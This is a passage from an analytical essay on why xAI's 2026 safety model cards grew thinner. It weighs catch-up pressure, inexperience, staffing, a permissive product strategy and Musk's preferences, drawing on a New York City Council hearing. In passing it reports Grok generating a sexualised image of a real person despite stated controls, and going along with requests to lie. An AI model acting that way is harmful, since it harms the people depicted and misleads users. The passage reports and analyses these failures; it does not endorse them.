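In 2026, xAI published its model cards sooner after each launch. Catch-up pressure would explain this if xAI had drawn level with its rivals, though the new laws could have had the same effect. But catch-up pressure doesn't explain why the content got thinner. The summer cards left out the hijacking test and the alignment audit, which xAI had already built and could have run again. xAI also deleted its numerical limits on dangerous queries and dishonesty, which saved hardly any work because it kept measuring both.

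Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed to testify under oath at the New York City Council's AI safety hearing on 5 October 2026, but the council had to subpoena xAI, Stan reported the week before (*'These firms owe it to the public'*, 2026). xAI still did not attend, and testified eleven days later, after what Menin described as the threat of continued legal action. *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* (CBS News, 2026) confirms the order of events.

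The hearing is the clearest case of xAI resisting even though compliance, which meant sending one manager to New York, would cost a company of its size almost nothing. It shows that xAI was unwilling to answer to outsiders, which isn't quite the same as objecting to safeguards. Menin told the witness that she had used Grok to make a sexualised image of herself within seconds, nine months after X announced its restrictions, and asked how that was possible under Grok's "strict controls". The Riverdale Press' *'Unable to produce answers to basic questions'* (2026) reports that Castillo Madrid said her safety team "could look into that specific instance". So xAI apparently had a safety team in October, despite what Musk had said about such departments in February.

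The other companies attended but received little praise. Carmen De La Rosa, who chairs the council's technology committee, said that AI companies in general had been unable to answer basic questions about guardrails and whistleblowers.

### Inexperience, a small staff and a permissive product

Inexperience alone can explain some of the record, without catch-up pressure, founder preference or opposition to caution. xAI was two years old in 2025, and inexperienced people make honest mistakes, such as running a multilingual refusal test only in English or publishing scores with the wrong label. Such mistakes should not systematically err in one direction, and they should become rarer with practice. xAI corrected several of them on its own initiative.

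But inexperience is only a partial explanation. Fortune reported in 2023 that Musk had recruited from Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and that Hendrycks would advise the company, so xAI had access to people who knew how other AI companies worked. It also had months of warning before the image feature reached X.

A small safety staff would explain why the documents were late and contained careless errors, and why some tests appear in one model card but not the next. It would also make every emergency slower to resolve. But it can't be a complete explanation, because xAI chose how many people to hire. If Kim's figure is right, a company that could build a data centre in 122 days had only three people on safety training, and the reason for that would again be haste, Musk's preferences or a principled opposition to caution.

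A permissive product strategy may be the most serious rival explanation. xAI promised in 2023 that Grok would answer "spicy questions" that other systems reject, and it later added flirtatious companions and a "Spicy" setting for images. A company selling that product would be strict where restrictions lose it few customers and lax where they would drive people away. The record fits this quite well. Grok 4.5 did not comply with any requests about child sexual abuse in xAI's tests, and the filters on biology and chemistry cover narrow topics that few users ask about. xAI was much looser about insults, sexualised pictures of adults and going along with requests to lie.

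This strategy is also a way of catching up. A late entrant can win users by offering what its established rivals refuse to offer, and it would then drop even precautions that take no time, because they reduce sales. Several of the objections above don't rule out catch-up pressure in this wider sense. But it is hard to distinguish from Musk's preferences, since he sets the strategy and seems to like the result.

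### Which explanation holds up where

The best argument for catch-up pressure is that it requires no special motive. Companies ahead of xAI have cut corners too, and people who had recently left Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the New York council that the culture at those companies was reckless. Coxon described a mindset of "Move fast, break things, fix them later", according to Izaguirre. xAI had more ground to make up than any of them, so the race very likely affected it too.

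The same testimony also weakens the catch-up explanation. If the leaders are reckless as well, being late can't be the main reason for recklessness. xAI was at or near the top of independent rankings in 2025, when its documentation was at its worst, and leaving out the items that required the least work saved it no time. Its staff may still have felt behind, as the complaint about the "catch-up phase" suggests. But a company can always feel behind somebody, and if that feeling is enough to explain the omissions, the prediction that they will fade can never be proved wrong.

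Founder preference explains the political direction of Grok's faults, which neither haste nor inexperience can explain. Musk's own statements support this explanation, since he announced that he would change Grok's answers and said he had worked on the prompt himself. Founder preference explains the safety documents much less well. There is little evidence that Musk cares whether a virology test has a limit, his public warnings suggest he would want more testing rather than less, and Kim claims that Musk wanted safety processes. There is still no direct evidence that Musk was involved in the February or May edit.

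Those who believe that xAI opposed caution on principle can point out that Musk called safety departments "fake", that a former employee said Musk equates safety with censorship, and that Kim's boss allegedly thought the whole effort useless. They can also note that xAI stayed away from the council and removed its limits, when it could easily have attended and kept them.

However, xAI also repeatedly did things that an opponent of caution would have had no reason to do. It signed the Seoul commitments and the EU's safety chapter, built filters for biological and chemical weapons, and published a dishonesty rate that broke its own rule. In April 2026 it ran an alignment audit that no law specifically required. A May 2026 headline linked by Claims Journal lists xAI, Microsoft and Google among companies that would give the government early access to their models. People at xAI are known or alleged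 to have expressed contempt for powerless departments, dislike of censorship and despair about the future, but these objections are too different to form a principle that a whole company could follow.
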